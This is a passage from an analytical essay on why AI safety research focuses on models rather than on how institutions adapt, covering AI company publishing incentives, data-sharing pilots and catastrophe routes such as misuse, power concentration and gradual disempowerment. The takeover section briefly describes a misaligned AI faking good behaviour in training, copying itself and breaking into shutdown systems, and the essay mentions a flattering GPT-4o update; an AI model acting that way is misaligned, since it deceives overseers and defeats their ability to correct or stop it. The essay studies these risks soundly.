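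Measurability therefore seems to affect mostly which problems researchers choose within their own profession. It helps explain why a machine learning researcher studies red-teaming rather than deskilling, and perhaps why an economist studies employment rather than the courts. Training programs and employers better explain why AI safety recruited so many more machine learning researchers than economists, which measurability alone doesn't explain, though they too may prefer machine learning because its results are easy to judge.

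### The case for tractable problems

Researchers are often right to choose problems they can make progress on. Suppose solving one problem would do five times as much good as solving another, but a researcher has a 2% chance of solving the first and a 20% chance of solving the second. The second has twice the expected value (1 × 0.2 = 0.2, compared with 5 × 0.02 = 0.1), so the researcher should choose it even though it is less important. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has mentored about 60 fellows at MATS, considers both importance and tractability. He starts with the obstacles to a good outcome, then picks the parts that researchers can study on today's models.

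Vague questions also make it hard to tell good work from bad. In the discussion of Dai's essay, one supporter asked how anyone could know who was doing useful work on illegible problems and who was wasting their time. A funder has the same difficulty with a proposal to study "AI and the future of democracy". It would be much easier to judge a proposal to find out how many more cases a court could hear if its clerks used AI to summarize the filings.

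This is a good defense of research on models, but researchers who rely on it can confuse what is easy to measure with what is easy to fix. A benefits office might clear its backlog by hiring twenty clerks. Proving that the clerks caused the improvement could take a year and a comparison with other offices, but claimants would be better off even without that proof. A researcher who avoided the problem because the proof was slow would give up a fairly tractable way to reduce harm.

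### What automated research could change

AI may soon do much more of the research whose results a computer can check. Most of the technical organizations MATS interviewed expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. They also expected less demand for junior staff who carry out technical work.

This suggests that automation could widen the gap in output between research on models and research on institutions, though the interviewees did not say so. Suppose a project on a model takes 14 days of human work and one day of computing. If AI cuts the human work to a tenth, the project takes 2.4 days instead of 15, and a team can complete about six times as many. Suppose a study of a new benefits rule takes two weeks of analysis after 50 weeks of waiting for data. The same saving on the analysis shortens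 the study from 52 weeks to 50.2, a reduction of less than 4%. By some accounts, AI is also better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones, so the saving on the benefits study might be even smaller.

If experiments on models become easy to run, another one will add less to a researcher's reputation, and some people may move to questions where human judgment is still scarce. MATS found growing demand for people who can manage research and turn technical work into action, especially in governance. Safety researchers might then publish an even larger share of their papers on models while putting less of their own time into them. Whether they used the freed time to study institutions would still depend on whom the training programs had recruited. AI could help a lawyer compare the appeals rules of all fifty states in an afternoon, for example, but the field would first need people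 interested in that question.

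## What AI companies gain and lose by studying their effects on society

AI companies hire many newcomers to AI safety, and researchers elsewhere build on what the companies publish. Among the generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, those from five companies were cited 119,845 times, compared with 78,858 for those from six American universities, although the universities had published more than twice as many.

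Google DeepMind accounts for 58% of the companies' citations, and the other four companies would trail the universities without it. But the data seem to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, since a researcher may cite a company's paper only because it describes the model used in an experiment. Still, the gap between companies and universities is large enough that a company's reasons for avoiding a subject could affect what people study elsewhere.

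### Safety research that improves the product

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) give the best earlier analysis of these reasons in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by type of research, and asked whether each type would help a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation, or make its AI systems more useful.

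The largest group of papers (39%) covered training models on human feedback. The best-known version of this training began as a safety technique but also improves the product. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor versions that bring quick benefits over speculative ones such as debate.

Interpretability came second, with 24%, and fits the commercial explanation less well because most customers never notice it. It might help a company design better models, but it could also make regulation more likely, because a government can hardly require companies to explain their models' decisions before anyone knows how to. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may explain why. They left values out of their analysis, so they couldn't test this.

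They also expected companies to keep neglecting three topics: interactions between AI systems, systems that are safe by design, and deliberately misaligned models built for study. They didn't include AI control, even though the companies had published no papers on it. By 2025, Arb Research listed all three companies among those working on control. This modestly supports analyzing incentives as well as counting papers.

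Delaney and colleagues excluded research on the settings in which people use AI, so their count doesn't measure how much companies study institutions. But we can still ask how the same three incentives apply to such research. Suppose an economist at Anthropic studies how benefits offices cope with AI-written claims. The study wouldn't make Claude much better at anything, and it might lead regulators to ask how many of the claims Claude wrote. Of the three incentives, only reputation clearly favors doing the study.

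The reputational incentive has probably grown since 2024. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged an initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026). The company gave few details, but said the money would pay for research trials and evaluations of promising public policies. It also proposed government responses to three levels of disruption, starting at 5% unemployment. The actual rate at the time was 4.3%.

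Studying whether such a policy works is research on institutional adaptation in the strict sense. Anthropic and OpenAI were both moving toward going public at the time, so each had a reason to look responsible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he warns about job losses to give policymakers and companies time to adapt. Both motives could be real, and a benefits office could use the results whatever the motive.

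### The cost of finding harm

A company's records of how people use its products can reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulation. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies keep these records private partly because they fear lawsuits. Suppose a company's study finds that its chatbot makes lonely teenagers more isolated. A family suing the company could use the study to show that it knew about the harm. Without the study, the family would have less evidence.

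The threat of lawsuits can also encourage research, since a company that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to find and fix it early. But it much more clearly discourages publication, so published papers are a poor guide to what a company knows. Strauss and colleagues cite Facebook, which studied how its algorithms harmed users and kept the findings from the public (*We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…*, AI Disclosures Project, 2025).

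Research can also fail to influence a company's own decisions. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, and users complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later wrote that it had been researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had no test for this behavior in its release process. Strauss and colleagues blame competition for users. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the update an honest technical mistake, because he thinks OpenAI's culture favors useful answers over keeping people on the site.

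Publishing can also put a company at a disadvantage to its competitors. If five chatbots are equally harmful and only one company publishes a study of its chatbot's harms, its customers may switch to the other four. Every company might prefer that all five publish, but each would risk losing customers by going first.

Companies have even less reason to propose limits on their own market power. Amodei suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could help pay for a basic income, and Anthropic wants the government to be able to block models that pose a catastrophic risk. Both measures could cost Anthropic money, but they would also apply to its rivals, whereas a cap on market share would mainly hurt the leading company.

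### OpenAI's economists

In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that most of the staff would join other teams, while the economic researchers would report to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. OpenAI kept studying the economy but lost a group with a broader role. About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by that August, so the company may have been losing interest in safety generally rather than in social questions specifically.

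Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarizes a 2025 WIRED report that OpenAI had grown "more guarded" about publishing its economists' unfavorable findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this, including Tom Cunningham, who moved to METR. Without seeing the unpublished findings, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI withheld them because they were unwelcome or because the evidence was weak.

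According to Morningstar, the company's economists have since estimated, in an April 2026 study, that 18% of American jobs were at relatively high risk in the near term, and that even these were more likely to change or grow in number than to disappear. An honest study could well reach that result, but its publication doesn't show that the company would also publish less reassuring ones.

OpenAI has since opened some of its data to outside economists. Its call for proposals (OpenAI, 2026) offered each project $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, or $115,000 for a full year. It lists 14 projects in the first group, along with three part-time economists in residence and three visiting graduate students. If all 14 projects ran for a year, they would cost about $1.6 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

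The call invites questions that few AI safety papers address, including how AI affects access to benefits, employment agencies and tax administration. It also asks about market concentration and dependence on platforms, so OpenAI is evidently willing to let outsiders study market power. Researchers keep independence in design and analysis, but they must sign a confidentiality agreement, share interim findings and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says this review covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The last criterion is vague enough that a cautious researcher might avoid subjects likely to embarrass the company.

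### Anthropic's teams

Anthropic's societal impacts team had nine people in late 2025. Its head, Deep Ganguli, described the team's job as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have incentives not to publicize. According to The Verge's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, neither OpenAI nor Meta had a direct equivalent.

In March 2026 the company combined this team with its economists and its Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of its models, to form the Anthropic Institute. The Decoder put the initial staff at around 30. Anthropic promised to report candidly on what it learns. It hired the neuroscientist Matt Botvinick to lead work on AI and the rule of law, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Some of these employees test models, but the rest are a sizable group in a field where perhaps a few dozen people work on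 adaptation.

Their share of the company's output is also much larger than you would expect from the conference counts. Anthropic's *Research* page credits 30 posts to the societal impacts team and 28 to the economists, compared with 50 for alignment, 39 for the red team and 35 for interpretability. The first two teams account for 32% of the five teams' posts. This figure overstates their share of the company's research because Anthropic publishes many alignment posts on a separate site.

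Most of this work concerns users and the economy, and little of it seems to be about courts or public agencies. The best-known example is Anthropic's Economic Index. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), the first edition used about a million conversations from one week, and Anthropic published the data hoping other companies would do the same. Techzine noted that the data excluded customers who connect Claude to their own software, and so missed many business uses.

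Some of Anthropic's findings are unflattering. It has reported that people used Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake political accounts. In September 2026 its economists published scenarios for 2030. In the most extreme one, nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact…* (2026).

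The report on misuse is better evidence of candor than the job scenario, because a company takes a greater risk when it publishes evidence that its own product has already hurt someone. A forecast that AI will transform the economy gives investors reason to think the technology is powerful, and nobody can sue Anthropic over layoffs that might happen in 2030.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) is harder to interpret. It surveyed about 2,000 Claude users and found that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. That finding is convenient for a company that earns more when people use Claude more. It also agrees with research on older technologies, such as video games, so there is no particular reason to think it false. But other researchers would find it more convincing if an outside group had found the same thing using its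 own questions.

Studying society can also help a company sell its product. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes using the team's findings to improve Claude. This gives the company a lasting reason to pay for research on users. The company doesn't get the same benefit from learning how long people wait for a hearing.

The economists may also influence what the company builds. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, told a Harvard audience that his team is testing whether the company can steer AI toward helping workers rather than replacing them. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI Toward Augmenting Workers* (2026), he said he didn't know whether this was possible. If this worked, it would change the company's product without making public agencies any better prepared, though they might have fewer layoffs to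 deal with.

### What outside researchers can see

Companies hold nearly all the evidence about how people use their models. In MIT Technology Review, Guo reports that researchers complain companies release only the data they want others to see. One of these researchers, Anka Reuel of Stanford, helps lead the AI Observatory, which collects and analyzes real conversations as an independent check.

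Anthropic ran a more open experiment in 2026, letting groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations from April and May (Anthropic, 2026). The company could review the work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy. The groups were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company, a stronger guarantee than OpenAI's review path offers.

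The researchers never saw the conversations themselves, though. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and software grouped the answers into categories. If a question forces Claude to name a problem in each conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong. Such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the original conversations. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected bad wording had made them misleading.

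Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) mentions two further limits. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, which may have made awkward findings less likely. It also left out all data from its Team, Enterprise and API customers. Courts, hospitals and agencies that use Claude officially are probably among those customers, so the pilot could reveal little about how institutions use it.

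### Universities and existential risk

Company incentives can't be the whole explanation, because universities also concentrate on models. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, high-risk uses and behaviors came up almost as rarely in university papers as in company papers. About 15% to 35% of papers on testing dealt substantively with AI after its release, and the share was similar for universities and companies. Safety and reliability made up 12% of university research on generative AI and 16% of company research.

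The differences between company and university papers are roughly what one would expect from companies' incentives. Factual and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, came up in 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers. Misinformation, which mostly hurts people other than customers, came up in 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers. The company figures come from only 24 papers on errors and eight on misinformation, so these differences are suggestive at best. They fit the view that incentives influence which risks companies study, while something else keeps both groups focused on models.

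Academic careers may help explain why few AI safety researchers study how institutions adapt to AI. Delaney and colleagues observe that interpretability suits universities because it produces publishable papers and doesn't require the largest models. Companies may also indirectly limit academic research by not sharing usage logs. But they don't control court files or unemployment records, so company secrecy can't explain why few computer scientists study those.

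Strauss and colleagues also argue that a preoccupation with existential risk leads researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger. They say this preoccupation spread from early writing on the subject to companies and then to universities. Some of this is surely true, since someone who fears that an AI system will escape human control has good reason to study the system.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company known for its emphasis on safety, and its teams studying social and economic effects also seem to be among the largest at any AI company. One company can't settle the matter, but its example suggests that concern about existential risk doesn't have to crowd out research on society when somebody funds both.

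### What wider access would change

Using usage data, the Stanford group of outside researchers found that more than half of the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI low-stakes tasks. These higher-stakes tasks came up most often when someone wanted professional guidance, for example on a legal or financial question.

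A researcher with regular access to usage data could count how many people ask Claude for help with a disability claim each month. If the number doubled, benefits offices might have some warning before the claims arrived. The data wouldn't show whether people filed the claims, whether the claims were valid or how long the applicants waited. The offices have that information, so a useful study would need both sets of records, detailed enough to compare by region and month but not to identify anyone.

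Anthropic found its pilot slow and expensive to run, and hasn't decided how far to expand it. Strauss and colleagues want a more permanent arrangement for high-risk uses, in which companies would share activity logs, detailed traces of what their systems did, and documentation of each model. Academics would see limited samples, auditors would see more, and regulators could demand the rest.

They also propose legal protection for companies that share data, and compare it to American banking law. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and nobody can sue them over a report they file in good faith. But an AI company has more to fear from lawsuits over the harm its logs reveal than from lawsuits over sharing the logs. Protection modeled on banking law wouldn't cover that harm. If lawmakers extended it to do so, companies would share more willingly, but injured users might get no compensation.

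The duty to report may be the more useful part of the comparison. If every large AI company had to share the same records, none would lose customers by being the first to share them.

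## Which catastrophes could happen with well-behaved models

If society could suffer a catastrophe while every AI system followed its instructions, research on models would leave part of the danger untouched. The argument for rebalancing, which means raising the share of safety resources that goes to institutional adaptation, starts from this possibility. It has three premises:

1. Some catastrophes can happen even though AI models do what their operators want.
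2. Research on institutions can make these catastrophes less likely, and can do so in time.
3. The next unit of money or labor reduces more risk there than in research on models.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on whose wishes a model must follow to count as aligned. A model that helps a terrorist build a weapon is doing what its operator (the person or organization running it) wants, though presumably not what its developer wants. If a model counts as aligned only when it acts for the good of humanity, then almost any catastrophe it helped to cause would show that it was misaligned, and premise 1 would be false by definition. That definition wouldn't help anyone decide what people should study, so "aligned" here means aligned with the operator unless the text says otherwise.

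### Takeover by a misaligned system

Alignment research addresses takeover more directly than any other catastrophe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how it could happen. AI systems come to outsmart people, and some have goals that conflict with human interests, so they prefer a world they control. Such an AI might fake good behavior during training, then copy itself and break into the systems people would use to shut it down. An AI that wanted only what its operator wanted would have no reason to do this, unless the operator wanted to take over.

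A developer might know how to build a safe system and still not do it. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes a fatal crash in 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

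An AI company could face the same pressure if aligned systems were slower or more expensive than misaligned ones. Research on relieving that pressure falls mostly under developer governance, so the risk of takeover is some reason to do work outside the laboratory but little reason to work on courts or employment offices.

### Misuse

A model that does whatever its operator wants will help with an attack if the operator asks, so aligning a model with its operator doesn't prevent misuse. Developers therefore train models to refuse dangerous requests, which aligns them with the developer instead. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that this defense will always be brittle because the model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful.

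Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password. The attacker might use one model to collect public information about an employee and another to write a persuasive email. Neither task is malicious in itself, and the model that writes the email has no information showing whether it is for marketing or for fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work the same way whoever wrote the email. They accept that refusals hinder casual attackers.

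They extend this reasoning to biological weapons, arguing that whatever protects people from bioterrorism today, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, will also work against terrorists who use AI. That is true of each attempt, but AI may increase the number of attempts. Suppose existing controls stop 95% of them. With two attempts a decade, about one succeeds every century. If AI raises the number to 20 a decade, about one succeeds every decade, even though the controls still stop 95%.

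Misuse therefore clearly supports premise 1, as long as some models will help the attacker. Developers can reduce the number of such models, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can try to train away its refusals.

### Concentration of power

Alignment could make some seizures of power easier. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a dictator with an automated army and bureaucracy would no longer depend on them. The dictator would be safer the more reliably the machines obeyed.

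A developer could train its models to refuse to help with a coup. The models would then have to be aligned with a constitution rather than with whoever gives the orders, and a government might insist on a version for its army that simply obeys. A legislature could require several people to authorize any use of automated forces, or forbid one company from supplying both the police and the army. Studying such rules is a form of research on institutions, though a different one from studying unemployment insurance.

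Power could also become concentrated without a coup and without any model disobeying anyone. If AI replaced most workers, most income would go to people who own capital and land, and everyone else would struggle to regain influence through work. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a country or company with a temporary lead could use it to secure scarce minerals or sites for power stations before others saw their importance.

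### Conflict that nobody wants

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that analysts who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse see only the last step before the harm, when a system failed or a person abused it. They propose a structural perspective, which examines how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation affects their use of the technology. They compare a disaster to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

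Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's railways helped cause it because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

Nuclear deterrence depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a country could fear losing its weapons in a first strike and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't claim to know how plausible this scenario is.

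An aligned model wouldn't remove that pressure. If two rival governments each had a perfectly honest AI adviser, both advisers might correctly report that waiting was dangerous. Honest advisers could also help the governments negotiate, but nobody knows whether rivals cooperate more easily when all of them become more capable. Better advisers might find a compromise people had missed, or better ways to make threats. Treaties and ways to verify them would matter in either case, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more social scientists and historians to work on AI policy.

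### The gradual loss of human influence

Critics of model-focused research most often cite gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over more and more of the economy, culture and government to AI until they can no longer direct their own society. Kulveit and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people could be permanently disempowered and still be numerous and prosperous. The paper defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, with no realistic way to get it back.

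Kulveit and colleagues observe that societies have so far needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have had reasons to serve human interests. If AI can do the work, those reasons weaken. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies can ignore its citizens more easily. If AI systems also produce most of what people read and watch, that material may persuade people that handing over control is sensible. Each change makes the others easier, and no AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

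The early stages might involve people and AI working together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes teams of people and AI assistants that win business because they are much more efficient, even though their output departs from what people on their own would have valued. For example, a newspaper that let AI choose its stories might outsell one that didn't, even if its editors would have chosen different stories.

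Tom Davidson gives the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but asks why AI systems would end up with the money. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income. Workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. If AI does all the work and people own all the AI, the owners receive all 100. Humanity still receives all the income, but anyone who relied on wages alone now has none. Davidson therefore expects economic power to become concentrated among some people rather than pass to machines.

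He similarly doubts that the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they gave up their own power. If alignment works, they can ask a truthful AI system whether they are about to lose control. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

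Jan Kulveit replied that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control over it, because property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another participant objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. On this reading, the history of monarchy is a better analogy for a violent takeover than for a gradual one.

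Much of the disagreement is about whom a government's AI systems would obey. Kulveit expects institutions to align their AI systems with the institution rather than with the people nominally in charge. A republic whose systems obeyed the president personally would have become a dictatorship. If the systems were aligned with the institution, officials would mostly approve what the systems proposed. Davidson asks why officials who saw this coming wouldn't change the systems' goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power for themselves before AI takes over.

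Davidson also tried to construct the strongest argument that gradual disempowerment could happen even if alignment were solved. In his version, companies could build truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer flattery and a truthful system would make the company look bad, so no AI system warns anyone when the danger approaches. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still less worrying than a coup or a misaligned system that seeks power.

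The critics have the stronger argument about whether everyone would lose control, but that matters less for premise 1 than it seems to. If a few hundred people kept all the power and everyone else permanently lost theirs, that would still be a catastrophe in the broad sense of the term. Davidson thinks the same economic process could cause this without anyone planning a coup.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down, such as people noticing what is happening to them, forming movements and fighting back. He expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most capable systems arrive, because people act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail, for example, because customers who expect it to fail withdraw their money.

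Some people will surely resist, as Jedlička argues, but resistance has often worked because employers and governments needed the people who resisted. If a company has already replaced its workers, a strike by them costs it nothing. Voting and protest don't depend on labor in the same way, so people would have to use them early, and the institutions that protect these rights would matter more.

### Which institutions these routes involve

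Premise 1 holds for misuse, for concentration of power and probably for conflict between states, even if one rejects gradual disempowerment entirely. But most of these risks involve institutions other than those that handle layoffs. The relevant research is about who may command automated forces, how laboratories screen orders for dangerous materials, and how countries verify compliance with a treaty.

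Gradual disempowerment is the main exception. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version in which AI spreads widely, replaces workers and leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. Much of the management of this risk has to happen outside the model, by controlling how AI enters society and ensuring that people's needs are met. A study of unemployment insurance would be directly relevant here. But such insurance doesn't give people a say in how society runs, so a society could pay everyone generously and still meet the definition of permanent disempowerment.

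### The case for studying models first

Researchers can accept premise 1 and still have good reasons to work on models. Suppose they think a misaligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person) is the most likely cause of catastrophe. No court or regulator could restrain such a system once it existed, so preparing institutions would be of little use unless alignment succeeded. If it succeeded, people could ask the aligned system to help them redesign unemployment insurance, draft treaties and clear the courts' backlogs. On this view, it makes sense to solve alignment before preparing institutions.

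Davidson suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until the problem is developing and people can use powerful AI against it, because a gradual process gives them time to understand it as it unfolds. A takeover or coup, by contrast, may be too late to stop by the time it is obvious.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects people to hand over power voluntarily in a vicious cycle, even if developers align AI with its users. He thinks this will happen by default if nothing worse happens first, and that people are unlikely to survive it for long. If he is right, we can't count on aligned AI to repair the institutions, because people would already be giving their authority away.

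MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more specific reply to the plan to wait. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, creating problems they call grand challenges. By their definition, how people handle a grand challenge changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. They agree that aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems, but argue that some will arrive before it does. They add that some solutions work only if people adopt them beforehand, such as agreements to share power and reforms to slow-moving institutions.

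The power-sharing example is persuasive. Rivals can agree to share power while none of them knows who will win. Afterwards the winner has little reason to agree, and an aligned AI system would help the winner keep its gains. We therefore can't assume that aligned AI will fix our institutions without considering whose AI it is. This objection has much less force for a backlog of disability claims, which an office could clear later with better tools, although many claimants would suffer in the meantime.

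Beliefs about risk probably help explain why so much safety research concerns models. If most people in a field expect either a rogue system or a malicious user, they will test systems and train them to refuse harmful requests. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe described dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse as the prevailing approach, and worried that it would lead policymakers to consider too few problems and solutions. Kulveit and colleagues write that fears of misuse and of an abrupt takeover have motivated most work on existential risk from AI, including work on governance.

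This evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have followed researchers over time to see whether those who changed their minds about the danger also changed what they study. Research topics could also shape beliefs, since someone who has spent five years studying how models deceive people may come to see deception as the main threat. And belief in an AI takeover can't explain why so few of the university computer scientists who don't share that belief study institutions.

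### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that superintelligence is the main danger. They call AI a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, meaning that it may transform society, but people can control it and its effects will take decades. They offer this as a worldview and the outcome they consider typical, and say they can't be certain of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people lose control of AI only if it becomes more capable and then uses that capability to gain power. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep growing and would instead limit each system's power through audits, monitoring,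 restricted access and automatic shutoffs.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because nobody yet knows whether it is real. They think research could settle the question, much as further measurements settled whether an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032. Astronomers gave it about a 2% chance early in 2025 because they didn't yet know its course precisely, though that course was already fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system that took its instructions too literally would fail in small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They treat a system that deliberately hides its aims as an engineering problem, though an important one.

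Their essay gives only qualified support to premise 1. They consider inequality, mass job losses in particular occupations and the decline of democracy extremely serious, but unlikely to be existential. They recommend resilience against catastrophic risks mainly because it would help no matter which view of AI is correct. For example, better-protected infrastructure would limit the damage from a terrorist attack, an accident or a misaligned system. So even people who reject premise 1 have a reason to study institutions. But the essay acknowledges that some of the policies it favors, such as releasing powerful models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

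In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan placed their position on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects.

| | Takes bottlenecks less seriously | Takes bottlenecks seriously |
|---|---|---|
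| **Takes AI's potential seriously** | Superintelligence will sweep obstacles aside; many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics | Institutions will set the pace and need reform; Kapoor and colleagues |
| **Takes AI's potential less seriously** | Not described | Existing institutions should stay as they are and technology should fit them |

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show how their approach differs from others. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply only that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could speed up the trials without making them less safe.

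They call resilience "the most neglected component today" among defenses against AI risk, and say that few people work in their part of the chart. They give no count for either claim. They were also announcing a nonprofit to fill the gap, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), so they have an interest in the gap being real. The low share of policy papers at AI conferences fits these claims, but doesn't show that resilience is more neglected than every other defense. STABL plans to measure the benefits and harms of AI, study disruption in labor markets and elsewhere, and propose institutional reforms. It will also test how close AI is to automating AI research.

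### How their premises look after 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction of slow adoption on history. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors. Use of generative AI also looked light in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used it but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's 2026 findings mostly fit this account, since they show no widespread job displacement. But the growing employment gap for young workers suggests that employers can stop hiring much faster than they reorganize.

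Self-driving cars support the prediction too. Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. In Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The regulator still limited where the cars could operate, even though they were apparently safer on average than human drivers.

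Other evidence is harder to reconcile with their view. They wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. Since then, outside researchers have found that people often use Claude for higher-stakes tasks. Hospitals and agencies may adopt AI slowly while their staff consult it on their own. The rogue AI hacks of 2026, which exposed a gap in California's safety law, also count against the idea that organizations will catch badly behaved systems before giving them access to anything important.

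Kapoor and colleagues' claim that AI tends to favor defenders in cybersecurity now looks incomplete. AI finds software flaws very quickly, but people still have to fix them. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed, with 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. This supports what Kapoor and colleagues say about bottlenecks, but here the bottleneck slows the defense, because an attacker can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it.

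Whether AI will soon automate AI research is less settled. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, but see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the test with newer models. If agents start to pass, capabilities could advance much faster, though Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that adoption would still be slow.

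Slow adoption protects people from some of these catastrophes much better than from others. It would give governments time to respond if AI gradually replaced workers and officials. It offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. It also offers little reassurance about war, because Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis, and a government that fears a rival may adopt a weapon long before trusting it.

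## Whether research on institutions can change outcomes in time

The second premise of the argument for rebalancing is that research on institutions can make catastrophes less likely, and soon enough to matter. For that to be true, adaptation has to reduce harm, and research has to make institutions adapt sooner or better than they otherwise would. For example, a hospital with backup power will probably lose fewer patients in a blackout, but a study that recommends backup power achieves nothing if the managers already agree and can't afford a generator.

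### Road deaths

Cars are a good test of whether adaptation reduces harm, because they have killed many people and the records go back more than a century. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the adaptation framework, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing.

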